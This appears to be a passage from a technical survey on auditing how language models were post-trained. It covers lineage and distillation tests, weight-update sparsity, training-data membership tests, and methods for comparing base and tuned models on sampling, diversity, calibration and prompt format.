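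The score is the same in both directions, so it can establish that two models share an ancestor but not which came first. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat would count as related, though neither descends from the other. Release dates often settle the order. Where they don't, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, propose a test based on probabilities. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and models later fine-tuned from it keep the increase. A fine-tuned model should therefore give higher probability than its parent only to the examples from its latest round of training.

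On 25 small family trees of models, this method identified 74% of parents when the testers had the actual training examples. Random guessing would have found about 17% in the seven-model trees. The testers also need the original ancestor, the full list of fine-tuning tasks and every intermediate model. The last condition would not be met if an SFT checkpoint between the base and the final model was unpublished.

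#### When only text is available

A model behind an API may return only text. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 on which the suspected parent confidently and consistently chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. They then count how often the model being tested makes the same mistakes, rotating the order of the options. In an illustration, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shared 39 of its base model's 40 answers, while Qwen3-1.7B shared 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the contrast comes from the selection of questions.

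Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is good enough to check one named parent but not to search a long list. If a researcher tests 100 possible parents and only one is correct, the test finds on average 0.88 true parents and 0.99 false ones, so slightly less than half of the matches are right.

Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as relatives, so a match could mean either that the tuned model started from the parent's weights or that it was trained on the parent's answers. They also assume that the provider doesn't recognise the test questions and change the model's answers.

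### What kind of update did training make?

Two models can descend from the same base through entirely different training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, looked for a trace of the method in the number of weights that training changes. Their measure, update sparsity, is the share of weights that stay the same:

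$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

The study counts a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most $10^{-5}$. In the main comparison of ten public checkpoints, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed unchanged during reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An appendix reports a lower figure of 53.2% for a preference-trained Mistral model.

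The controls in the same study undermine the simple test that these figures suggest, in which a sparse update means reinforcement learning or DPO and a dense one means SFT.

| Training | Model | Data close to the model's own outputs? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | 86.0% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | Yes | 80.8% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | Yes, after SFT on similar data | 81.4% |
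| SFT on selected samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of the same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 69.4% |
| SFT | Tülu 3 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

SFT on a model's own selected answers produced weight updates as sparse as those from reinforcement learning, while DPO on unfamiliar text produced updates as dense as those from ordinary SFT. Sparsity is therefore more closely related to the data than to the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. The KL penalty, another possible explanation, made almost no difference in a GRPO run, where sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

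The test also needs the checkpoints from immediately before and after the training stage in question. Suppose SFT leaves 10% of the weights unchanged and DPO then leaves 80% unchanged. At most about 10% of the weights will match between the base and final models, which is what SFT alone would produce. A researcher who has only those two checkpoints cannot tell from sparsity whether DPO took place.

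#### Does low precision create the sparsity?

All the checkpoints in the study store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00006. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ in their own runs. With common optimisers such as Adam, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so a weight of 0.02 would need more than 100 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

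Reinforcement learning usually uses much lower learning rates than SFT, so some of the apparent difference between the methods may be a difference in step size that rounding has exaggerated.

The choice of tolerance also inflates some figures. Tightening it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ lowers the unchanged share from 96.0% to 71.8% for Eurus 7B, a preference-trained model, and from 80.8% to 52.5% for the PPO model in the table, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeekMath 7B. All three shares remain far above the 6% to 15% for SFT, so the tolerance does not explain the difference.

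However, a stricter tolerance cannot recover changes that rounding has erased. Recovering them would require the 32-bit copies of the weights that training software often keeps. A fair test would also run SFT and reinforcement learning at the same learning rate. The lost changes probably matter little for performance. When Mukherjee and colleagues froze the weights that had appeared unchanged and repeated the training, average scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME.

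#### A trace that follows the algorithm

A sparse update can still have high rank. The reinforcement-learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. LoRA, a common way to save memory, learns the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, so the change can use only a few independent directions. An update with very low rank, apart from rounding, would therefore suggest LoRA, but it would not show whether the developers used SFT or reinforcement learning, because LoRA works with either.

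Within LoRA, the way the update spreads over its directions does seem to depend on the algorithm. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed SFT into GRPO one step at a time on eight Llama and Qwen models. They first replaced reference answers with the model's own correct answers, then subtracted the average reward for each question, and finally switched to newly generated answers. GRPO concentrated the update in fewer directions at every learning rate, while SFT spread it out at moderate ones. This difference appeared when they subtracted the average reward. The source of the answers, which matters a lot for sparsity, made little difference here.

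The two studies measure different properties, so they don't contradict each other. The LoRA result is hard for an outsider to use. SFT also concentrated the update at very low and very high learning rates, so concentration alone does not identify reinforcement learning. The pattern develops during training, so tracking it requires a series of adapters from one run, which developers rarely publish.

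#### From a measured sparsity to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a measurement favours one explanation over another. Suppose a developer releases versions of a model from before and after a final training stage, which the model card describes only as "alignment". A researcher decides to count the change as sparse if more than 60% of the weights are unchanged, then compares the two versions and finds that 80% are.

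The reference cases come from the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. All ten checkpoints in their main comparison of reinforcement learning and preference training were sparse, and none of the three from ordinary SFT were. Samples this small should not produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the researcher adds one sparse and one dense case to each group:

$$P(\text{sparse}\mid\text{RL or preference training}) = \frac{10+1}{10+2} \approx 0.92$$

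$$P(\text{sparse}\mid\text{ordinary SFT}) = \frac{0+1}{3+2} = 0.20$$

The likelihood ratio is $0.92/0.20 \approx 4.6$. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 82%.

The developer might instead have used rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own best answers. Both such cases in the study were sparse, so the estimated probability of a sparse update under rejection sampling is $(2+1)/(2+2) = 0.75$, and the likelihood ratio is $0.92/0.75 \approx 1.2$. A 50% prior would rise to 55%. The measurement is moderate evidence against ordinary SFT and almost none against rejection sampling.

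The two ratios also depend on which models the researcher includes. Adding the Mistral model at 53.2% and the Zephyr model at 7.7% to the first group lowers them to about 3.9 and 1.05. More SFT checkpoints would help most. With those two models excluded, the first ratio would rise from 4.6 to about 20 if 20 SFT checkpoints were available and all were dense. The calculation treats the checkpoints as independent, though several share a developer or a base.

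### Which teacher did the model learn from?

A distilled model inherits its teacher's habits but not its weights, so tests for a teacher have to use behaviour. One approach would be to see which candidate teacher's answers the student considers most probable. This works badly, because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead measure how much more probable the answers became during training. They take an earlier relative of the student, such as its base, as the reference. For a teacher's answer $y$, the score is

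$$\ell_{\text{reference}}(y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token, which is lower for more probable text. Suppose that the loss on one teacher's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and on another's from 0.8 to 0.75. The second teacher's text is still the more probable, but the first has the higher score, 0.30 against 0.05, and is the likelier teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models on text from known teachers and identified the right teacher out of four candidates every time. When they used the same probabilities without a reference, two of the three teachers were never identified. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for six official R1 distillations and for s1.1-32B, a model trained on R1's output. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

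Deciding whether the list contains the teacher at all is harder. For this, Rawat and colleagues require the best candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin. When they set the margin using other students of the same teacher, 63 of 76 decisions were correct, but only 46 were correct when the teacher was new. They also tried removing the true teacher from the list. The test then never identified a wrong model if the teacher was familiar, but it did in 5 of 19 cases if the teacher was new. The results for new teachers are more realistic, because an investigator usually doesn't know the teacher beforehand.

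The method needs the teacher's full reasoning. Given only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Most companies with closed models publish at most a summary of the reasoning, so their models are difficult to test as teachers. Unusual instructions during distillation also cause problems. When a special prompt format changed the teacher's style, the method found the teacher for two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own writing to the teacher's prompt raised this to three.

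#### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also examined three models whose teachers are uncertain. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two QwQ releases, so the dates fit. But reinforcement learning could also have made QwQ-32B's reasoning more like R1's without any R1 text in the training data. The team's controlled tests cover only SFT on one teacher's outputs, so they cannot rule this out.

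For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have no suitable earlier relative with public weights, so the team used GPT-2 XL, which is much older and built differently. The team calls the result highly uncertain.

A second clue is that o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. The test compares how well a model predicts o1's text with these characters intact and with codes in their place. Four student models trained on o1's text showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Gemma 3 12B, included as a control because Google was unlikely to have distilled o1, still had a statistically significant gap of 0.037. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its statistical significance, and even a large gap is only a reason to investigate further.

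#### Why many weak signals can give a clear answer

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) treats distillation as a formal hypothesis test. Chen and Du trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then checked how closely each model predicted the teacher's text. Single examples separated the two groups poorly, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Combining 500 examples per model separated the groups perfectly.

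As a rough estimate, if scores follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.67 means the group averages are about 0.62 standard deviations apart. Adding up the scores of 500 independent examples multiplies this distance by $\sqrt{500}$, to about 14 standard deviations. Examples from one model aren't fully independent, so the real gain is smaller, but 14 is far more than is needed to tell the groups apart.

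Chen and Du had very favourable conditions, because they knew which questions the suspect models might have been trained on and trained the comparison models the same way. With 50 independent models for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An outside researcher could rarely afford to train 100 comparison models the size of a commercial model.

### Was a particular dataset in the training data?

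Some training claims are about data, such as the claim that a developer used a certain preference dataset. Membership tests try to determine whether a model was trained on a given example, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 13 such methods under realistic conditions in *WildTrace*. They trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on 2.15 million SFT examples, then 260,000 preference pairs, then 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and held back comparable examples at every stage.

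The best method had an average AUC of 0.558, barely better than guessing. On general questions, its AUC was 0.758 for SFT data, its highest result, but only 0.544 for DPO and 0.491 for reinforcement learning. SFT raises the probability of one specific answer, which leaves a clearer trace than training on a preference between two answers or a reward for whatever the model writes.

Older studies often reported much better results because they used small training sets. In *WildTrace*, the AUC of one method fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million. Comparing the tuned model with its base helped, but results still worsened as the training set grew. With this comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.89 for 100,000 examples and 0.70 for a million.

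The choice of unused examples can also create a false result. When Zhang and colleagues compared general questions with mathematics problems, neither of which the model had trained on, a standard test separated them with an AUC of 0.949 because it detected the difference in subject, not membership in the training data. Combining many examples worsens this problem because it strengthens a bias in the comparison as much as a real signal. Testing a whole dataset requires unused examples from the same source, which usually only the dataset's creator has.

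#### Prompts used for verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no fixed answer whose probability a tester could check, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for changes in behaviour. They sample several answers to a prompt from the model before and after the reinforcement learning, then measure how much more often it succeeds afterwards and how much its probabilities change. In mathematics, this gave an AUC of about 0.8.

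Liu and colleagues' test performs much better than the near-random results for reinforcement learning in *WildTrace*, whose 13 methods do not include it. But it requires more access: the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, token probabilities from both that checkpoint and the trained model, and a program that can check the answers. The main experiments also used labelled examples from the same kind of data. The signal is weak for prompts that the earlier checkpoint could already solve, because training had little left to change. The test also assumes that the developer used verifiable rewards, so it can help identify the training prompts but cannot confirm the training method.

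#### Extracting training examples

Extraction is a more direct test. The tester lets a model write freely, or gives it the beginning of a suspected example, and searches the output for long exact matches. Some base models have reproduced whole benchmark questions this way, including the spelling mistakes. A long match is strong evidence that the model saw the text somewhere if the wording is distinctive, but not if it is predictable. Four models reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande because its sentences come in near-identical pairs. Failure to extract an example is only weak evidence that the model never saw it, since models can learn from text without being able to repeat it.

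Even a certain match between a model's output and a dataset does not show which training stage used the data. A researcher who extracted a Tülu 3 answer from an Olmo 3 model might conclude that the model learned it during SFT, although the base model had already been trained on the Tülu 3 data during midtraining. Running the same extraction on the base model would reveal the mistake.

### What a record of the training would add

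Developers could make much of this testing unnecessary by keeping verifiable records. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes whenever the file does. A developer who publishes hashes of its checkpoints and datasets during training cannot later replace those files unnoticed. Hashes do not show how the developer got from one checkpoint to the next, and they cannot link a model to its fine-tuned versions, because any change to the weights produces a new hash.

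In proof-of-learning, the developer records the intermediate steps of training by saving checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the order of the data and the training settings. An auditor then reruns selected segments and checks that each leads to nearly the same weights as the next saved checkpoint. If a segment can be rerun only with a reward model fitted to human preferences, the auditor has direct evidence of RLHF, which none of the tests on finished models can provide. The audit could be confidential, so the developer would not have to publish the data.

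As Thakur and Khoury point out, models already on the market lack such records. A record also covers only the training that the developer chose to log. If it starts at a checkpoint labelled "base", an auditor can verify every later stage and still not know how many instructions the midtraining data contained.

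## Measuring the difference between the two models fairly

Once researchers know which two checkpoints they are comparing, they have to decide what to measure and under what conditions. These choices can reverse the result. For example, when two measures were applied to the same stories from Google's Gemma 3 12B, one showed that post-training made them much less varied and the other showed that it made them more varied.

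### Entropy and distance from a target

Entropy works well for questions with a one-token answer, but it doesn't depend on which answer gets which probability. If a model is told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time but does the reverse, the entropy is still 0.88 bits.

Total variation distance compares the model's answers with a target:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

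Here $P(x)$ is the share of answers equal to $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the share that the target requires. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have no answers in common. For the reversed A and B it is 0.40. The measure needs a known target, which a request for a story does not have. It also treats all wrong answers alike, so answering 50 instead of 51 counts as much as answering 1.

As an example, suppose a researcher asks a base model and its tuned version for a random digit 100 times each and gets these invented counts:

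| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Tuned | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 5 | 0 |

The target is 10 of each digit, or 100 in total. The base model's counts differ from the target by a total of 20, so its distance is $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.20 = 0.10$. The tuned model's counts differ by 128, which gives a distance of 0.64. The entropy is 3.26 bits for the base model and 1.44 bits for the tuned model, and the maximum for ten digits is 3.32 bits.

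A perfect random generator would do no better than the base model, which looks slightly biased, especially towards 7. Over 100 draws, the generator's counts would also be uneven, with an average distance of about 0.12 and an average entropy of about 3.26 bits. Over 1,000 draws, the average distance would fall to about 0.04. A researcher should calculate this noise level before describing a small distance as a bias.

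Both measures also ignore order. A model that counted from 0 to 9 ten times would get a perfect score on each.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* applies total variation distance to a practical problem. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents and assume that repeated calls will vary as people's answers do. A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, began by testing this assumption on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction changed which option the model chose but did not make its answers vary.

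GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, much as text-davinci-002 had favoured 97 in janus's test. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o chose 37 in 52% of calls.

#### The gaps for Llama, Mistral and Qwen

GPT-4o has no public base model, so the team tested three pairs of open models, each with a base model and its tuned version. They used five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven choices among five. Each model answered 200 times per target at temperature 1. The base models received three worked examples in plain text, and the tuned models received only the question in their chat template. The table gives the average distance from the target.

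| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tuned | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Gap, before rounding | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Base, second run | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Tuned, second run | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

A model that always gives the target's most likely answer has a distance from the target of one minus that answer's target probability. Averaged over the five targets, this distance is 0.54, exactly the score of the tuned Qwen model, which had collapsed completely. The tuned Llama model was less extreme, and on the 70/30 split it was closer to the target than its base model (0.02 against 0.15). The base models were not good samplers either, since a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with 200 draws.

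The study calls Llama's training "RLHF-based", which is true only in the loose sense. Mistral's public description mentions only SFT. So at least two of the three gaps appeared without any reported RLHF in the narrow sense.

#### Does any further training have this effect?

The team also tested Qwen2.5-Coder to see whether any long period of further training would damage sampling. Alibaba made this model by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens that the study describes as non-instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and much better than the instruction-tuned model's 0.540. This is good evidence that more training alone does not cause the collapse, though it comes from one model, and outsiders cannot check that its data contained no instructions.

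OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints are public, and the distance grew with each training stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures do not show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone.

#### Moving gradually from base to tuned weights

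The halfway Qwen2.5 model described earlier comes from an experiment in which the team tested a series of models with the weights

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the difference between the tuned and the base weights. At $\alpha=1.25$, the model goes a quarter of the way beyond the tuned one.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
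| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Every model in this table received the same plain-text prompt with three examples, so the increase must come from the weights. The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much the prompt format contributed to the earlier gaps. Qwen's tuned model scored 0.540 in its chat template but 0.459 with the plain prompt. Its gap from the base model was therefore 0.34 when the formats differed and 0.26 when they matched, so the format may account for somewhat less than a quarter of the original gap. For the OLMo 2 SFT model, the format made almost no difference (0.321 against 0.317).

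#### Describing a distribution

The same models did much better when they could give a whole distribution in one answer. When asked for a list of 20 draws, Llama's base model had an average distance of 0.08 and its tuned version had 0.06. A researcher who tested only lists would have concluded that post-training did no harm, even though the tuned version was clearly the worse sampler with one draw per call.

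GPT-4o showed the same contrast on 100 opinion questions with known survey results. Its distance from the survey results was 0.46 when it played individual respondents and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly. More than half of the respondents it played gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls.

### Random integers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8B and 70B, with Meta's own tuned version and with three Tülu 3 checkpoints, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. At each size, all the tuned models were trained from the same base model, so differences between base models cannot explain the results.

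Each model produced 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so post-training may have amplified an existing preference.

West and Potts used Pearson's chi-squared divergence, which squares the differences:

$$\chi^2(P,Q)=\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

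The tuned models' scores were at least roughly ten times as high as their bases' (higher is worse), but such ratios depend on the measure. In the digit example above, the tuned model is about six times as far from the target as the base by total variation distance and about 50 times as far by chi-squared, because squaring the differences gives much more weight to a single digit that the model picks too often.

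#### Sequences that look more random

When West and Potts asked for ten integers in one answer, the ranking partly reversed. Three of the four tuned 70B models came closer to equal frequencies than the base did. They managed this by avoiding repeats, as people often do when they try to look random. In ten truly random draws from eleven integers, the chance of no repeats is

$$\frac{11!}{11^{10}}\approx 0.15\%$$

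or about one sequence in 650. For every tuned model, it was the most common outcome. The base models most often repeated three integers, which is also the most common result for a true random generator. The base models were therefore more random, even though their overall frequencies were sometimes less even.

#### Playing against an informed opponent

West and Potts also tested games in which predictable players lose. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that used the model's move probabilities to choose the best reply. The 70B base model lost a net 15 points per 100 rounds, the SFT version 21, and the other versions 34 to 50. In hide and seek with seven hiding places, a perfectly random player would score a net 71 points. The 70B base model scored 51, the SFT version 6, and the rest between −30 and −38. These scores describe a worst case, since few real opponents have access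 to a model's probabilities.

In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original but tended to find the tuned models' poems more pleasant. A study of "creativity" could therefore favour either kind of model, depending on which quality its judges rated.

### Variety in longer texts

For stories and essays, researchers usually collect many answers to the same prompt and compare them. A common lexical measure is distinct-$n$:

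$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{total number of such sequences}}$$

The share of distinct words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words. This measure also treats two paraphrases of the same story as different, so it could miss much of the loss of variety in a model whose stories all end at a wedding party.

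Semantic diversity aims to capture differences in meaning. Software turns each of $M$ answers into an embedding $e_i$ and averages the distances between all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(e_i,e_j)$$

The distance $d$ is usually one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two outputs, so the result depends on the embedding model. Nonsense can score very high on diversity because it resembles nothing else. Researchers should therefore report answer quality alongside diversity, or at least the share of outputs that answer the request. If they discard outputs that don't, they need to say how many they discarded from each model.

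#### Output length can reverse the result

Tuned models often write much longer answers than their bases. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, show how much this matters. Let $h_t$ be the entropy of the next-token distribution at step $t$, and $N$ the length of the answer. Their main measure, canopy entropy, is the average total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}h_t\Big]$$

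and they prove that it equals the entropy of the whole answer, including its length. The branching factor instead describes a typical step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among.

They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B, with canopy entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

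| Task | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Canopy entropy, base | Canopy entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.98 | 1.15 | 487 | 57 |
| Coding | 3.24 | 1.04 | 492 | 16 |
| Sentence completion | 9.49 | 1.71 | 1,084 | 513 |
| Stories | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

For stories, the tuned model's branching factor was 75% lower than the base model's, but its canopy entropy was 29% higher. The tuned model had fewer options at each step but wrote much longer stories, with the team's figures implying an average of about 1,120 tokens, compared with about 330 for the base model. The branching factor is the better measure of how predictable the next word is. Canopy entropy comes closer to measuring the range of complete stories, although it also counts differences in wording that leave the story unchanged.

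Some of the difference in length probably came from the prompts. Cheng and colleagues note that the base models often treated a story request as a short text to continue. The base model might have written longer stories if the prompt had included an example.

They also regressed semantic diversity on token entropy, controlling for length and task. At the average entropy rate, tuned models gave less diverse answers than base models, but their diversity rose much more steeply with entropy, with a slope of 2.01 compared with 0.69. The same drop in token entropy therefore goes with a different loss of semantic diversity in each model, so a study of semantic diversity has to measure it directly.

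### Calibration

To measure how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with average accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. A low calibration error does not imply high accuracy. For example, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

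The best-known evidence on post-training is a plot in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was much worse after post-training. The plot covers one model, and OpenAI never released its base version, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or find out which part of the training was responsible.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence on open-ended questions by sampling answers and grouping those that mean the same. If eight of ten samples name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence in Paris is 80%. By this measure, base models were well calibrated across question-answering tasks, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke that calibration.

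Their explanation starts from next-token prediction. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time. In a simplified case with two possible answers, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.8-0.4\ln 0.2\approx 0.78$$

and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.67. Pretraining tends to remove errors that are this easy to fix. A reward for correct or popular answers gives no comparable reason to keep a second answer at 40%.

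The theory predicts good calibration only if the model can easily tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Written-out reasoning makes this harder, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that it also broke calibration. Many tuned models reason before they answer unless prompted not to. If the base model answers directly and the tuned model reasons first, the measured loss of calibration combines the effects of training and reasoning.

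### Behavioural scores and judges

Some qualities of an answer, such as thoroughness and helpfulness, have no natural formula, so researchers ask people or another language model to score the outputs. Comparing base and tuned models directly on these scores is of limited use because the base model often doesn't answer the question.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself. They asked 40 questions, then repeated them with a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". Judges rated the comprehensiveness of both answers side by side. The restriction lowered the ratings of seven tuned models by 14% to 48%, and judges preferred the unrestricted answer in 77% to 100% of pairs. For the base models, they preferred it in 45% to 59% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if the restriction made no difference.

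The restricted answers lost content as well as length. In a sample of answers, only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted version also appeared in the restricted one. But when the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or "the", they kept 59% to 96% of the length. They could write a full answer under the restriction, but usually didn't when the restriction was given with the question.

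This is strong evidence that the tuned models are fragile. The contrast with the base models is harder to interpret, because a base model that ignores the ban will also show no drop. Short or rambling answers also have less room to get worse. A fair comparison should therefore report how often each model followed the ban and how good its answers were without it.

The measured difference also depends on how judges score answers. When a judge rated each answer separately, one model's average quality fell by 3.5%. When the same judge compared answers side by side, the drop was 23%. A judge who sees one answer alone may not notice what is missing from it. Two studies of the same model could therefore report a negligible effect and a large one just because they used different scoring methods.

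### Chat templates and prompts for the base model

The prompt is the most common source of unfairness. Researchers normally wrap the tuned model's input in its chat template and give the base model plain text, so the two models differ in both weights and input format.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) separated these effects by also running the tuned models without their template. The study tested eight pairs of models on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. A language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that an AI has no feelings, or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

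| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Post-training raised the disclaimer rate by 24 points in plain text, and the template added another 17. The usual comparison, which uses only the first and last columns, makes all 41 points look like an effect of post-training. In plain text, the tuned model also made almost three times as many claims of experience as the base model, although the usual comparison makes post-training appear to have reduced them.

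Training still partly causes the template effect, since the tuned models learned what to write after those markers. Researchers should include the template when studying how people will experience a chatbot, but use the same input for both models when studying what changed in the weights. Running all three conditions takes little more work than running two.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
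| Base and tuned model, same plain-text prompt | The effect of the new weights outside their usual format |
| Tuned model, plain text and chat template | The effect of the format on the tuned model |
| Base in plain text, tuned model in its template | Both effects together |

#### The case of Qwen3-1.7B

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how easily a format effect could be mistaken for a training effect. They asked models introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, and counted certain words in the answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base used "philosophy" in fewer than 9% of its answers and "experience" in 15%. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B used them in 34% and 35%.

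Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the base model a plain prompt that began with an instruction to answer the question, because it produced gibberish when it received the chat template. The tuned model kept its template. They warn that the comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the change in format, but a reader who saw only the word counts would probably credit the whole difference to training. The counts don't show how much each contributed. In Maczan's tests, the template strongly changed how models described themselves, so the format could account for a good part of the difference. Running the tuned model on the base model's plain prompt would have helped settle the question.

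#### Worked examples and varied wording

A base model often needs a few worked examples to recognise the task, but those examples can bias its answers. If all three sample answers to a random-number question are below 20, the model may continue with small numbers. It helps to use several sets of examples, rotate their order and give the tuned model the same examples in at least one condition.

Testing with a single fixed wording can also exaggerate the tuned model's lack of variety. The KAIST team found that paraphrasing open-ended questions raised the entropy of four tuned models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, while changing spacing and punctuation raised it by only 0.01. On the opinion questions, changing the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the respondent's description reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36.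 Researchers should decide in advance whether to measure how much a model's answers vary on one exact prompt or across the many ways people might ask the same thing.

### Temperature, cut-offs and hidden probabilities

Temperature 1 is the natural setting for comparing the models' own distributions, because it leaves their probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem for GPT-4o, just as it did not for text-davinci-002. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o made one answer about 2.5 million times as likely as the other. Reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

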